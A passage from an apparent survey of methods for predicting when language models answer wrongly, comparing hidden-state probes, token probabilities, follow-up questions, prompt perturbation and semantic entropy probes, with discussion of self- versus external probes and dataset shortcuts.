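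Snyder and colleagues also trained one classifier on all four signals together. For the three larger models, its average AUROC was about 0.63, while the activations alone reached 0.73. The combined classifier could have ignored the extra signals, so its lower score reflects a failure of training. They suggest that the larger input and the mixed design of the network made it hard to train. The experiment therefore can't show what the activations add to the probabilities. Reducing each set of inputs to one score before combining the scores, as Li and colleagues did, makes such a failure less likely.

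### Hidden states against the visible text

The text that a reasoning model writes before its answer may show that the reasoning is going badly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested how much a probe on the model's hidden states adds to what this text reveals. The base model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were artificial logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

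Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of each response, and left out responses that had already stated an answer by then. The predictors had to say whether the eventual answer would be right:

| Error predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean and lowest token log probability | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the question and the 48 tokens | 0.552 |
| Word counts from the question and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
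| Linear probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned to read the question and the 48 tokens | 0.770 |

The probe beats token probabilities alone by 0.243, one of the largest advantages in this literature, but it does not beat DeBERTa, a language model trained to judge the text. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the probe could still be modestly better or worse than DeBERTa. DeBERTa's score also depended on the grading method. When Kirin graded each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe stayed at 0.777. On a second set of questions, which used the new grading from the start, the two were again about equal.

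That second set had 1,164 harder puzzles, and Kirin strengthened the baseline by adding six facts about each puzzle to the token probabilities, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. The conditional gain was 0.153 over the token probabilities alone and 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109) with the six facts added. The stronger baseline is too strong in one respect, because it includes which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new puzzle.

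The probe's scores can't depend only on the difficulty of the puzzle. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, but simple word counts did so 75% of the time. In most pairs, the wrong response would state its answer sooner, and nearly all of the probe's success came from these pairs. Both methods may have picked up signs that the model would answer early.

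Kirin also found a problem with an earlier version of the combined predictor, which compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers and a handful of output features together in one step. The output features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the predictor was effectively the probe alone. The second set used a corrected version that compresses only the hidden states.

Repeated sampling removed the remaining advantage. Kirin found that once the model had finished several responses to a puzzle, combining the early probe with the agreement among those responses was not measurably better than using agreement alone to decide which answers to withhold.

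### Asking the model follow-up questions

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can still collect more evidence than one answer provides. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let the model answer and then put about 50 yes-or-no questions to it, each in a separate query. For question x, answer a and follow-up q_j, the feature is

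z_j = P("yes" | x, a, q_j)

A logistic regression predicts from these features whether the answer is right. Some of the follow-up questions are relevant, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and others are unrelated, such as "Can you create images?" The regression uses how the replies correlate with correctness, whether or not they are true, so it helps if a model is slightly more likely to say it can create images after a wrong answer. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences about forests and deserts still gave features that predicted errors, though usually less well.

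Sam and colleagues compared this method with a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over three Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the five tasks with fixed answer options, the follow-up predictor also received the probabilities of the options.

| Task | Hidden state | "Do you think your answer is correct?" | About 50 follow-ups |
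|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open questions) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| HaluEval (recognising false content) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| DHate (recognising hate speech) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

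On the two open-ended tasks, the follow-ups did much better than the hidden state for every model. On the other five tasks, the hidden state did better in 9 of 15 cases, most clearly on hate speech.

The hidden-state probe was probably weaker than it could have been. Sam and colleagues used one token position and a default penalty on the probe's weights, whereas Bar-Shalom and colleagues used validation data to choose the layer and token.

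The comparison also gives the follow-up method more computation. For each follow-up question, the model processes its answer again and computes the probability of "yes" from a new hidden state. By the data-processing inequality, that state contains at least as much information about the error as the probability does. The results therefore show that making the model process its answer again helps, not that outputs contain more information than hidden states. A probe on the hidden states from the same extra queries would be a fairer comparison. Sam and colleagues report no predictor that combines hidden states with follow-up answers, so the gain from adding hidden states is unknown.

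The method did worse on the closed models that are the main reason for using it. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on the two open-ended tasks, its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, and a simpler output-based score beat it in three of the four cases. But it was the best method on mathematics and programming problems, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.79.

### Changing the prompt and comparing the answers

*Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only the text of the model's answers. The researchers ask the same question several times and alter the prompt in ways that should not change the answer. They translate it into French and back, reorder or repeat some of its sentences, or remove common words such as "the". If the answers change, the original answer is less likely to be right.

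Each kind of alteration gives two features, the number of different meanings among the answers and the average number of words the answers share. For example, the five answers "excellent", "great", "bad", "subpar" and "fantastic" have two meanings. For long answers, another feature measures whether one part contradicts another. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 graded answers turns the features into a probability that the answer is right.

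Across four models and four sets of questions, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 and beat the best competing score in every case, by up to 0.14. On summaries, its AUROC was lower, from 0.57 to 0.77. The competing scores were also all black-box, but none was trained on graded answers, so some of the method's advantage may come from its training labels. The experiment did not compare the method with a hidden-state probe.

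Features built from outputs mean the same thing for every model, which makes it easier to apply a predictor trained on one model to another. A regression trained on Llama's answers to trivia questions predicted GPT-4's errors with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.96 for one trained on GPT-4's own answers. A linear probe is harder to transfer because models' hidden states differ in length and in what each number represents.

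### What each method costs and what it needs

The methods differ most in what they require from whoever runs the model.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | Almost none |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | One weighted sum |
| Follow-up questions | Probabilities, or many samples | About 50 short queries |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text | Typically ten more answers |
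| Altered prompts | Text | Up to 25 answers, plus translation and comparison |

Snyder and colleagues note that all their signals come free with the answer except the attributions, which require repeated gradient calculations.

Sam and colleagues timed their method on SQuAD with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Asking all the follow-ups took 0.89 seconds per question and gave an AUROC of 0.95, while asking 5 to 10 of them took 0.17 seconds and gave about 0.90. Semantic entropy took 2.44 seconds and gave 0.52. The follow-ups are fast because the model needs only one token for each and can process them in parallel. If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, the user can estimate each one by asking the same follow-up repeatedly. In a test with GPT-3.5, repeated asking lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02, but it multiplies the number of queries.

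Pedapati and colleagues generated five answers for each kind of alteration. Using three lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03, so a user could generate 40% fewer answers with only a small loss in AUROC.

An outside user of a closed model can't apply a probe, however much it would add to a predictor built on outputs. Snyder and colleagues point out that the company running the model can. It could then give customers the resulting error score without revealing any hidden states.

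For such a company, the conditional gain can understate the value of a probe, because it ignores how much computation the baseline needs. The multiple-choice baseline of Li and colleagues uses six responses to each question. For Qwen, it scored 0.820, while a probe on the hidden state from a single response scored 0.829. A probe could therefore replace the extra responses even if adding it to the baseline improved nothing. It is unclear whether the probe would also beat the token probabilities of that single response, because Li and colleagues did not score those probabilities separately from the agreement between responses.

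## Whether a probe reads the model's own state or the difficulty of the question

Some questions are too hard for almost every model. A probe on Llama's hidden states that picks out such questions can predict many of Llama's errors without detecting anything specific to Llama. Hidden states do contain information about difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that linear probes on large models could predict how hard problems from a mathematics competition are for people, with a correlation of 0.88.

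One way to separate the two explanations is to run a second model, such as Qwen, on the same questions and train a probe on its hidden states to predict Llama's errors. If this probe does as well as one trained on Llama's hidden states, then the Llama probe needs only information that another model can extract from the question. Users of a closed model could then predict its errors by probing an open model on the same questions, provided they had the closed model's graded answers to train the probe.

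In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind, using models retrained to estimate the probability that they could answer a question. Two of the models, A and B, had the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each but were trained on different text. On 650 trivia questions that only A got right, A's average estimate was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On 826 questions that only B got right, A's average was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. Each model gave higher estimates on the questions that it alone got right, but only by 0.05 for A and 0.07 for B.

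Each model was also trained on the other's results. Model B predicted B's results better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but both predicted A's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863.

### Self-probes and external probes

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the test on frozen models. A self-probe reads the hidden states of the model whose errors it predicts, and an external probe reads those of another model. Both learn from the same labels, which record whether the first model answered correctly.

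The three base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each one, the external sources were the other two models and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. Three datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) tested factual knowledge, and two (MATH and GSM1K) tested mathematics. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model generated any answer, from every fifth layer. They trained a linear probe on each of these layers and averaged the AUROCs.

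On the full test sets, self-probes had little or no advantage over external probes. In a version of the experiment that added a fourth, larger model as a source, Gemma's self-probe beat the best external probe by about 0.02 on each factual dataset. The self-probes for Llama and Qwen scored about the same as the best external probe or slightly lower. In mathematics, external probes matched the self-probes for all three models, even when the external probes read the embedding model.

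Gemma's small lead is weak evidence of a private signal, because its hidden states were also good at predicting the other models' errors. They gave the best predictions in seven of the nine combinations of base model and factual dataset. Gemma may simply represent questions in more useful detail.

### How agreement can hide a private signal

Ashuach and colleagues argue that results on the full test sets can't show whether a probe reads the model's own state or the difficulty of the question. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Any signal in Qwen's hidden state that predicts Qwen's success would therefore also predict Llama's success on most questions.

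Suppose models A and B answer ten questions, and the task is to predict A's errors. The self-probe has a noisy signal of whether A answers correctly, while the external probe has a perfect signal of whether B does and gives a high error score whenever B fails.

| Questions | A's answer | B's answer | Self-probe's error score | External probe's error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Right | Right | 0.2 | 0.2 |
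| 4 | Right | Right | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6, 7, 8 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Pairing each of model A's five errors with each of its five correct answers gives 25 pairs. Each probe puts 16 pairs in the right order, ties on eight and gets one wrong, so both have an AUROC of (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80 on the full set. But on questions 9 and 10, where the models differ, the self-probe has an AUROC of 1 and the external probe has 0.

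High agreement doesn't by itself show that the same questions are hard for different models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Other studies do find more overlap in errors than chance would produce. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for accuracy and finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

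Probes on different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge the same claims. The average correlation between two models' mistakes on false claims was 0.25 for their text answers and 0.28 for probes on their hidden states. If models' errors keep becoming more alike, a signal specific to one model will be even harder to detect on a full test set.

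### Questions on which two models differ

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested each pair of probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. Each pair of models had about 800 to 3,000 such questions per dataset, except in GSM1K, which had only 142 to 216. The self-probe did better than the other probe in all nine combinations of base model and factual dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. Small neural networks gave the same result as linear probes. In mathematics, the self-probes again had no advantage.

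The paper reports a factual advantage of about 5%, which is the gain as a share of the distance between the best external probe's score and a perfect score. In the version with the fourth model, the gain in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034. These two measures imply that the self-probes' AUROCs were about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual datasets. Most of a self-probe's success on ordinary questions therefore seems to come from information that other models share.

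The researchers trained the probes on all questions and restricted only the test set to disagreements. If they had restricted the training set too, the external probe could have learned to detect B's success from B's hidden states and predict the opposite for A, because A is right exactly when B is wrong on those questions. In the table, reversing the external probe's scores would rank questions 9 and 10 correctly.

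But this method puts the external probe at a disadvantage. On the full training set, the external probe learns that A and B usually succeed on the same questions, but exactly one of them succeeds on each question in this test. A self-probe can therefore score higher without any private signal. Suppose a probe on A detects only how hard a question is, and gives questions 9 and 10 the same score. Its AUROC on those two is 0.5, while the external probe's is 0.

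This disadvantage arises only if B's hidden states contain a signal of B's own success, so it probably can't explain the whole result. In the factual tests, the self-probe did better whichever model in a pair was being predicted. At least one model in each pair therefore seems to have a private signal, though the experiment is weaker evidence that all three models do.

Another objection is that these questions are unusual and may lie at the edge of what the models know, where hidden states could behave differently. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes lost more. This reasonably answers the objection about difficulty, but the external probes' built-in disadvantage would also make them lose more.

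A better test would use all questions instead of selecting them by outcome. It would train one predictor on B's hidden states and another on both B's and A's, then measure how much adding A's improves prediction, much as Li and colleagues did with output-side information. Ashuach and colleagues report no such combined predictor.

Their comparison of layers supports the idea of a private signal in factual questions. On these questions, the self-probes had no advantage over the external probes in the early layers, but one appeared at around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth. This fits the idea that the model is retrieving facts from its own memory. When the researchers compared the best layers instead of averaging over all of them, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.08. On MATH, the difference stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K, the external probes were better at most depths.

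The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, has about four times as many parameters as the others. Its self-probe had no advantage on the full test sets. On disagreements, it led by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but not on Mintaka. When the researchers used Qwen3-32B as the external source for the three smaller models, the smaller models' self-probes still led in all nine factual cases, although two of the differences on Mintaka were no longer significant. The larger model's hidden states therefore didn't fully replace the smaller models' own.

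### Learning from other models' records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalized Correctness Models* that language models have little special information about their own correctness. They fine-tuned language models to read a question and predict whether a particular model would answer it correctly, rather than probing hidden states. In a second version, the predictor also read that model's response.

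If a model has private information about its own answers, it should predict them better than another model can. The table shows the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Whose answers | What the predictor reads | Qwen as predictor | Llama as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's | Question | 0.753 | 0.747 |
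| Qwen's | Question and response | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's | Question and response | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every row, including for Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute its large lead in the last two rows to greater knowledge, since a predictor that can produce the right answer can check the response against it.

Such differences in strength can hide a small private signal. To cancel them out, we can compare the average of the two self-predictions with the average of the two cross-predictions. With the question alone, the averages are 0.755 and 0.743, an advantage of about 0.01 for self-prediction. Two pairs of smaller models in the same paper give advantages of 0.009 and 0.005, and the two models of Kadavath and colleagues give 0.013. All four advantages are small enough to be due to chance, but self-prediction is ahead in every case.

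When the predictor also reads the response, self-prediction falls behind prediction by another model, by 0.017 for the two large models and by 0.014 for a smaller pair. A likely reason is that the error that produces a model's wrong answer also leads it to rate that answer as correct, while another model may not share the error. If so, a second model can judge a finished answer more accurately even if the first has some information before answering that the second lacks.

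Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models at once. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on one model each. It predicted whether Qwen3-8B's own answers were correct better than a version trained only on those answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. For Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers.

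The general predictor had as many graded answers as the eight specific ones combined, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. Still, its performance shows that much of what predicts one model's errors can be learned from other models. This result doesn't rule out a private signal, because Xiao and colleagues did not combine the general predictor with the base model's hidden states or report results on questions where the models differ.

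### Recalled associations that lead to wrong answers

A private signal might also show something other than whether the answer is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. A model may have learned to associate Barack Obama with Chicago. This association gives the right answer to a question about where Obama studied, but the wrong one to a question about where he was born. The hidden states look alike in both cases because the model is recalling a strong association, but they look different when the model has learned nothing about a person and names a city anyway.

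To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classified a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

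They trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

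The probes detected unassociated errors well, but so did a measure of the subject's popularity, which can be computed without access to any model. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors. A probe that detects whether a model has learned about the subject therefore detects something that is often true of other models too.

For the most popular subjects, 52% of the answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors, which are hard to detect, therefore made up nearly three in ten of the errors. A probe tested mostly on questions about obscure people would score higher than it would on questions about famous ones.

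This result follows partly from how associated errors are defined. They are wrong answers that depend strongly on attention to the subject, as correct answers do, so the two are bound to be hard to tell apart with a probe on attention. But changing the hidden states at the subject's name or the last token also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways, and that evidence depends less on the definition.

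Even so, the hidden states contain more than a sign of recall. On associated errors, the last-token probe reached 0.69, while the answer's probability was no better than guessing. The probe is too weak to rely on, but it detects some confident errors that the answer's probability does not reveal.

### How far the findings fit together

Ashuach and colleagues largely agree with Xiao and colleagues that, on ordinary test sets, another model predicts a model's errors about as well as the model itself does. They differ over whether this shows that a private signal is absent or only hidden. The tests on disagreements suggest that there is a small private signal for factual questions.

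Cheang and colleagues suggest that this signal might be whether the model has recalled a fact. Most models can recall facts about popular subjects but not obscure ones, so the signal would be largely shared between models. But models don't all recall exactly the same facts, so a self-probe could have an advantage when one model recalls something that another doesn't. In this account, the self-probe does read the model's own state, but that state doesn't show whether what the model recalled is true.

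Another experiment by Ashuach and colleagues fits this account. They replaced each question with a sentence containing only its names and nouns, such as "This text discusses X and Y". On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, probes kept about three quarters of their improvement over guessing. Much of the signal therefore depends on which people and things the question mentions, though it could reflect either the model's own familiarity with them or their general popularity.

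No one has yet tested the link directly. A direct test would compare self-probes with external probes separately on associated and unassociated errors. If the account is right, the self-probe's advantage should come mainly from detecting unassociated errors.

Tests of whether models can predict other aspects of their own behaviour have also given mixed results. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*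 (2026) concludes that such privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not reliable.

The lack of an advantage in mathematics is harder to interpret. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure determines its difficulty for every model. The timing of the probes may also explain the result, because they read the hidden state before the model began its answer. Mathematical answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long, compared with 32 for factual ones, so more of the outcome in mathematics may have depended on steps the model had not yet taken.

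Lugoloobi and colleagues found some signs of model-specific information in mathematics. On competition problems, their probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but at only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The correlation with success rate may be lower partly because they estimated some success rates from only five answers. Even so, for GPT-OSS-20B, the probe for the model's success predicted its failures better than ratings of difficulty for students did, so the model's errors depended on more than what people find hard.

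However, they did not test whether another model's hidden states would have predicted the errors just as well. It would also be useful to compare probes on the two models partway through a solution, with both models reading the same partial working. If the probe on the solving model's own states did better, those states would contain a sign of the coming error that the other model could not get from the text.

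## Whether a probe has learned to detect errors or only features of one dataset

A probe can predict errors well on one dataset by detecting a feature that happens to accompany errors there. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 short questions wrong and 60 of 100 long ones. A probe that detects only whether a question is long has an AUROC of 0.71. In a second dataset, the long questions might be long because they include helpful background, and the error rates might be reversed. The same probe would then have an AUROC of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

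A probe that relies on a shortcut can still be useful for new questions from the same source as its training questions. But a high AUROC from such a probe is weak evidence that it will work on other questions, or that the hidden states contain any information about errors other than the type of question.

### Controls for shortcuts

The simplest control is a predictor that receives only the suspected shortcut, like Di Cicco's prompt-length baseline for programming tasks. Another, which Di Cicco also used, is to remove the part of the hidden states that varies linearly with the shortcut. This leaves any nonlinear dependence in place, and if longer problems really are harder, removing length also removes some useful signal. Both controls require researchers to identify a possible shortcut first.

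Random labels test whether a probe is simply memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for probes that predict a word's part of speech. A control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes of similar accuracy.

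High selectivity doesn't show that a probe has learned to detect errors if randomizing the labels also destroys the shortcut, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign that the hidden states encode the property in question. If we shuffle the error labels across all 200 questions in the example, length no longer predicts them. The length-reading probe then scores 0.71 on the real labels and about 0.5 on the shuffled ones, so it looks selective. To show that the probe relies on length, we have to shuffle the labels separately among the short questions and among the long ones. The long questions then keep their 60% error rate, and the probe scores 0.71 on both the real and the shuffled labels.

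*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict success from states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so the control shuffles labels only within a position. The probes' AUROC was higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than each position's success rate.

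Control tasks are less suitable for comparing networks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes used a network with random weights, so the score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the random task hardly resembles language, since it would make a word like "love" always a noun or always a verb.

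Testing on another dataset can reveal shortcuts nobody thought of. A drop in AUROC is ambiguous, though, because errors on the new dataset may be harder for any method to predict. Testing an untrained score, such as confidence, on the same dataset helps show whether they are.

### Patterns in the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured the combined effect of shortcuts in the question without listing them. They gave each question to sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. sBERT can recognise a question's topic and form, but it is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama's hidden states. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

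Seo and colleagues describe several patterns that such a predictor can use. Llama may be good at one topic and bad at another. A question with two options is easier to get right by luck than an open one. Some answer keys are incomplete, such as one that accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, and a predictor can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

To reduce these effects, they removed two-option questions from Mintaka and HotpotQA. For Mintaka, ParaRel and Explain (a dataset with long answers), they also put different topics in the training and test sets. The table shows the AUROC before and after these changes. The confidence comes from prompting Llama to answer in one word.

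| Dataset | sBERT, question only | Probe on Llama's hidden state | Llama's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.78 → 0.74 |
| ParaRel | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.62 |

On the original ParaRel, sBERT achieved 84% of the probe's improvement over guessing. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.18 when the test set contained new topics. The probe beat confidence on all four original datasets but on only one of the changed ones. On the changed datasets, adding the hidden state to confidence lowered the AUROC by 0.01 on Mintaka and raised it by 0.02 on HotpotQA, 0.03 on ParaRel and 0.08 on Explain. The gain on Explain may be larger because a one-word answer gives little information about a long explanation.

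Seo and colleagues subtract sBERT's score from the probe's and attribute the difference, which was between 0.07 and 0.18 on the changed datasets, to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The difference probably overstates how much of the signal is specific to Llama, because another large model's hidden states can also reveal difficulty that sBERT does not capture, as they did in the external probes of Ashuach and colleagues.

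### Answers written for the benchmark

Shortcuts can also come from how researchers build a benchmark. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and a few of the methods on 11 other models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains a correct answer and a false one, both prepared in advance. A baseline that compares only the wording of these answers had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

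They then retested one of their probes, DRIFT, on answers that the model wrote freely. DRIFT averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at four layers, takes the differences between every pair of layers, and feeds them to a logistic regression. On HaluEval, its AUROC was 0.96 with the prepared answers and 0.62 with the freely written ones.

This drop is better evidence of a shortcut than the text baseline's 0.98. The baseline uses the reference answer, so its score shows that the text reveals the label, but doesn't show that the probes relied on the same clue. Some clearly did not, since a linear probe modelled on Azaria and Mitchell's scored only 0.54 on HaluEval. The drop may also occur because a model's own errors are plausible to that model. Azaria and Mitchell's probe had more trouble with such errors than with swapped facts.

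The prompts in the two remaining collections, HaluBench and RAGTruth, do not contain the answer. DRIFT and the linear probe both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, but 0.47 and 0.46 on RAGTruth, which is no better than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that these supervised probes detect a real signal on HaluBench and that RAGTruth remains unsolved.

Both conclusions are shaky. The paper gives the text baseline on HaluBench as 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another, so it is unclear how much of the 0.91 the text could explain. It also reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table gives 0.78 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten samples. HaluBench also has exactly 250 correct and 250 false answers for all twelve models, which suggests that the models processed existing answers instead of writing their own. If so, the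 probes were classifying given text rather than predicting the base model's errors.

### The signal at the answer and its transfer to other tasks

Many words in a long answer don't affect whether it is right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" does. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a language model to find such words, which they call exact answer tokens, and trained linear probes at those tokens and at other positions. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Winobias tests whether a model resolves pronouns according to gender stereotypes.

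| Error predictor | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Moving the probe to the exact answer raised its AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 over the better of the other two positions. The probe also beat the logit baseline there on all three tasks, by 0.10 on TriviaQA and much more on Winobias. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its lead over the baseline was smaller on TriviaQA (0.83 against 0.79) and Math (0.95 against 0.89).

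Most of this advantage disappeared when Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on the others. The probes rarely did better than the logit baseline on the new dataset, although most of their AUROCs were above 0.5, which earlier work had taken as evidence of a universal signal of truth. The probes that did beat the baseline had mostly been trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense questions.

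The test also favored the probes. The researchers chose the layer and token that worked best for the test dataset, and they reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. If a probe ranked errors in the wrong order and had an AUROC of 0.3, they therefore reported 0.7. Someone using a probe on unlabeled data wouldn't know whether to reverse its scores.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several kinds of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. Their results fit this but don't rule out a signal shared across datasets. If a dataset also contains a stronger signal specific to it, a probe trained on that dataset alone will rely mainly on the stronger one. Training on several datasets at once could make the shared signal easier to find. Linear correctness probes on vision transformers also transferred badly between image collections, so the problem extends beyond language.

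### Training a probe to predict disagreement between answers

A probe may transfer better if its training target depends less on the dataset. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answers to a question vary in meaning:

1. Sample ten answers to each question and group those with the same meaning.
2. Compute the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.
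3. Label each question as high or low in entropy, with a cutoff that best separates the two.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts this label from the hidden state of a single answer.

If seven of ten answers are Paris, two are Rome and one is Berlin, the entropy H is 0.80. If all ten are Paris, H is zero. The method doesn't require graded answers, and the probe needs no extra samples once it is trained.

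The researchers used the probe's estimate of entropy as an error score and compared it with a correctness probe. On the tasks used for training, the two performed about equally, with average AUROC differences between −0.02 and 0.03 across models. When the test task was absent from the training data, the entropy probe did better for every model, by 0.06 to 0.11 in five of six settings and by 0.02 in the sixth. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still outperformed both probes.

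In another test, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. A probe relying only on the question's topic would not have responded this way.

Probes trained to predict entropy can also rely on features of one dataset. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, probes predicted Llama-2-7B's entropy very well even from early layers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probes were detecting yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings.

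Entropy probes also did badly in *PARALLAX*, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.67. The use of prepared answers may explain much of this. How widely a model's own answers vary depends on the question, so that variation is little help in identifying which of two prepared answers is false.

### Which signals of code correctness survive a change of data

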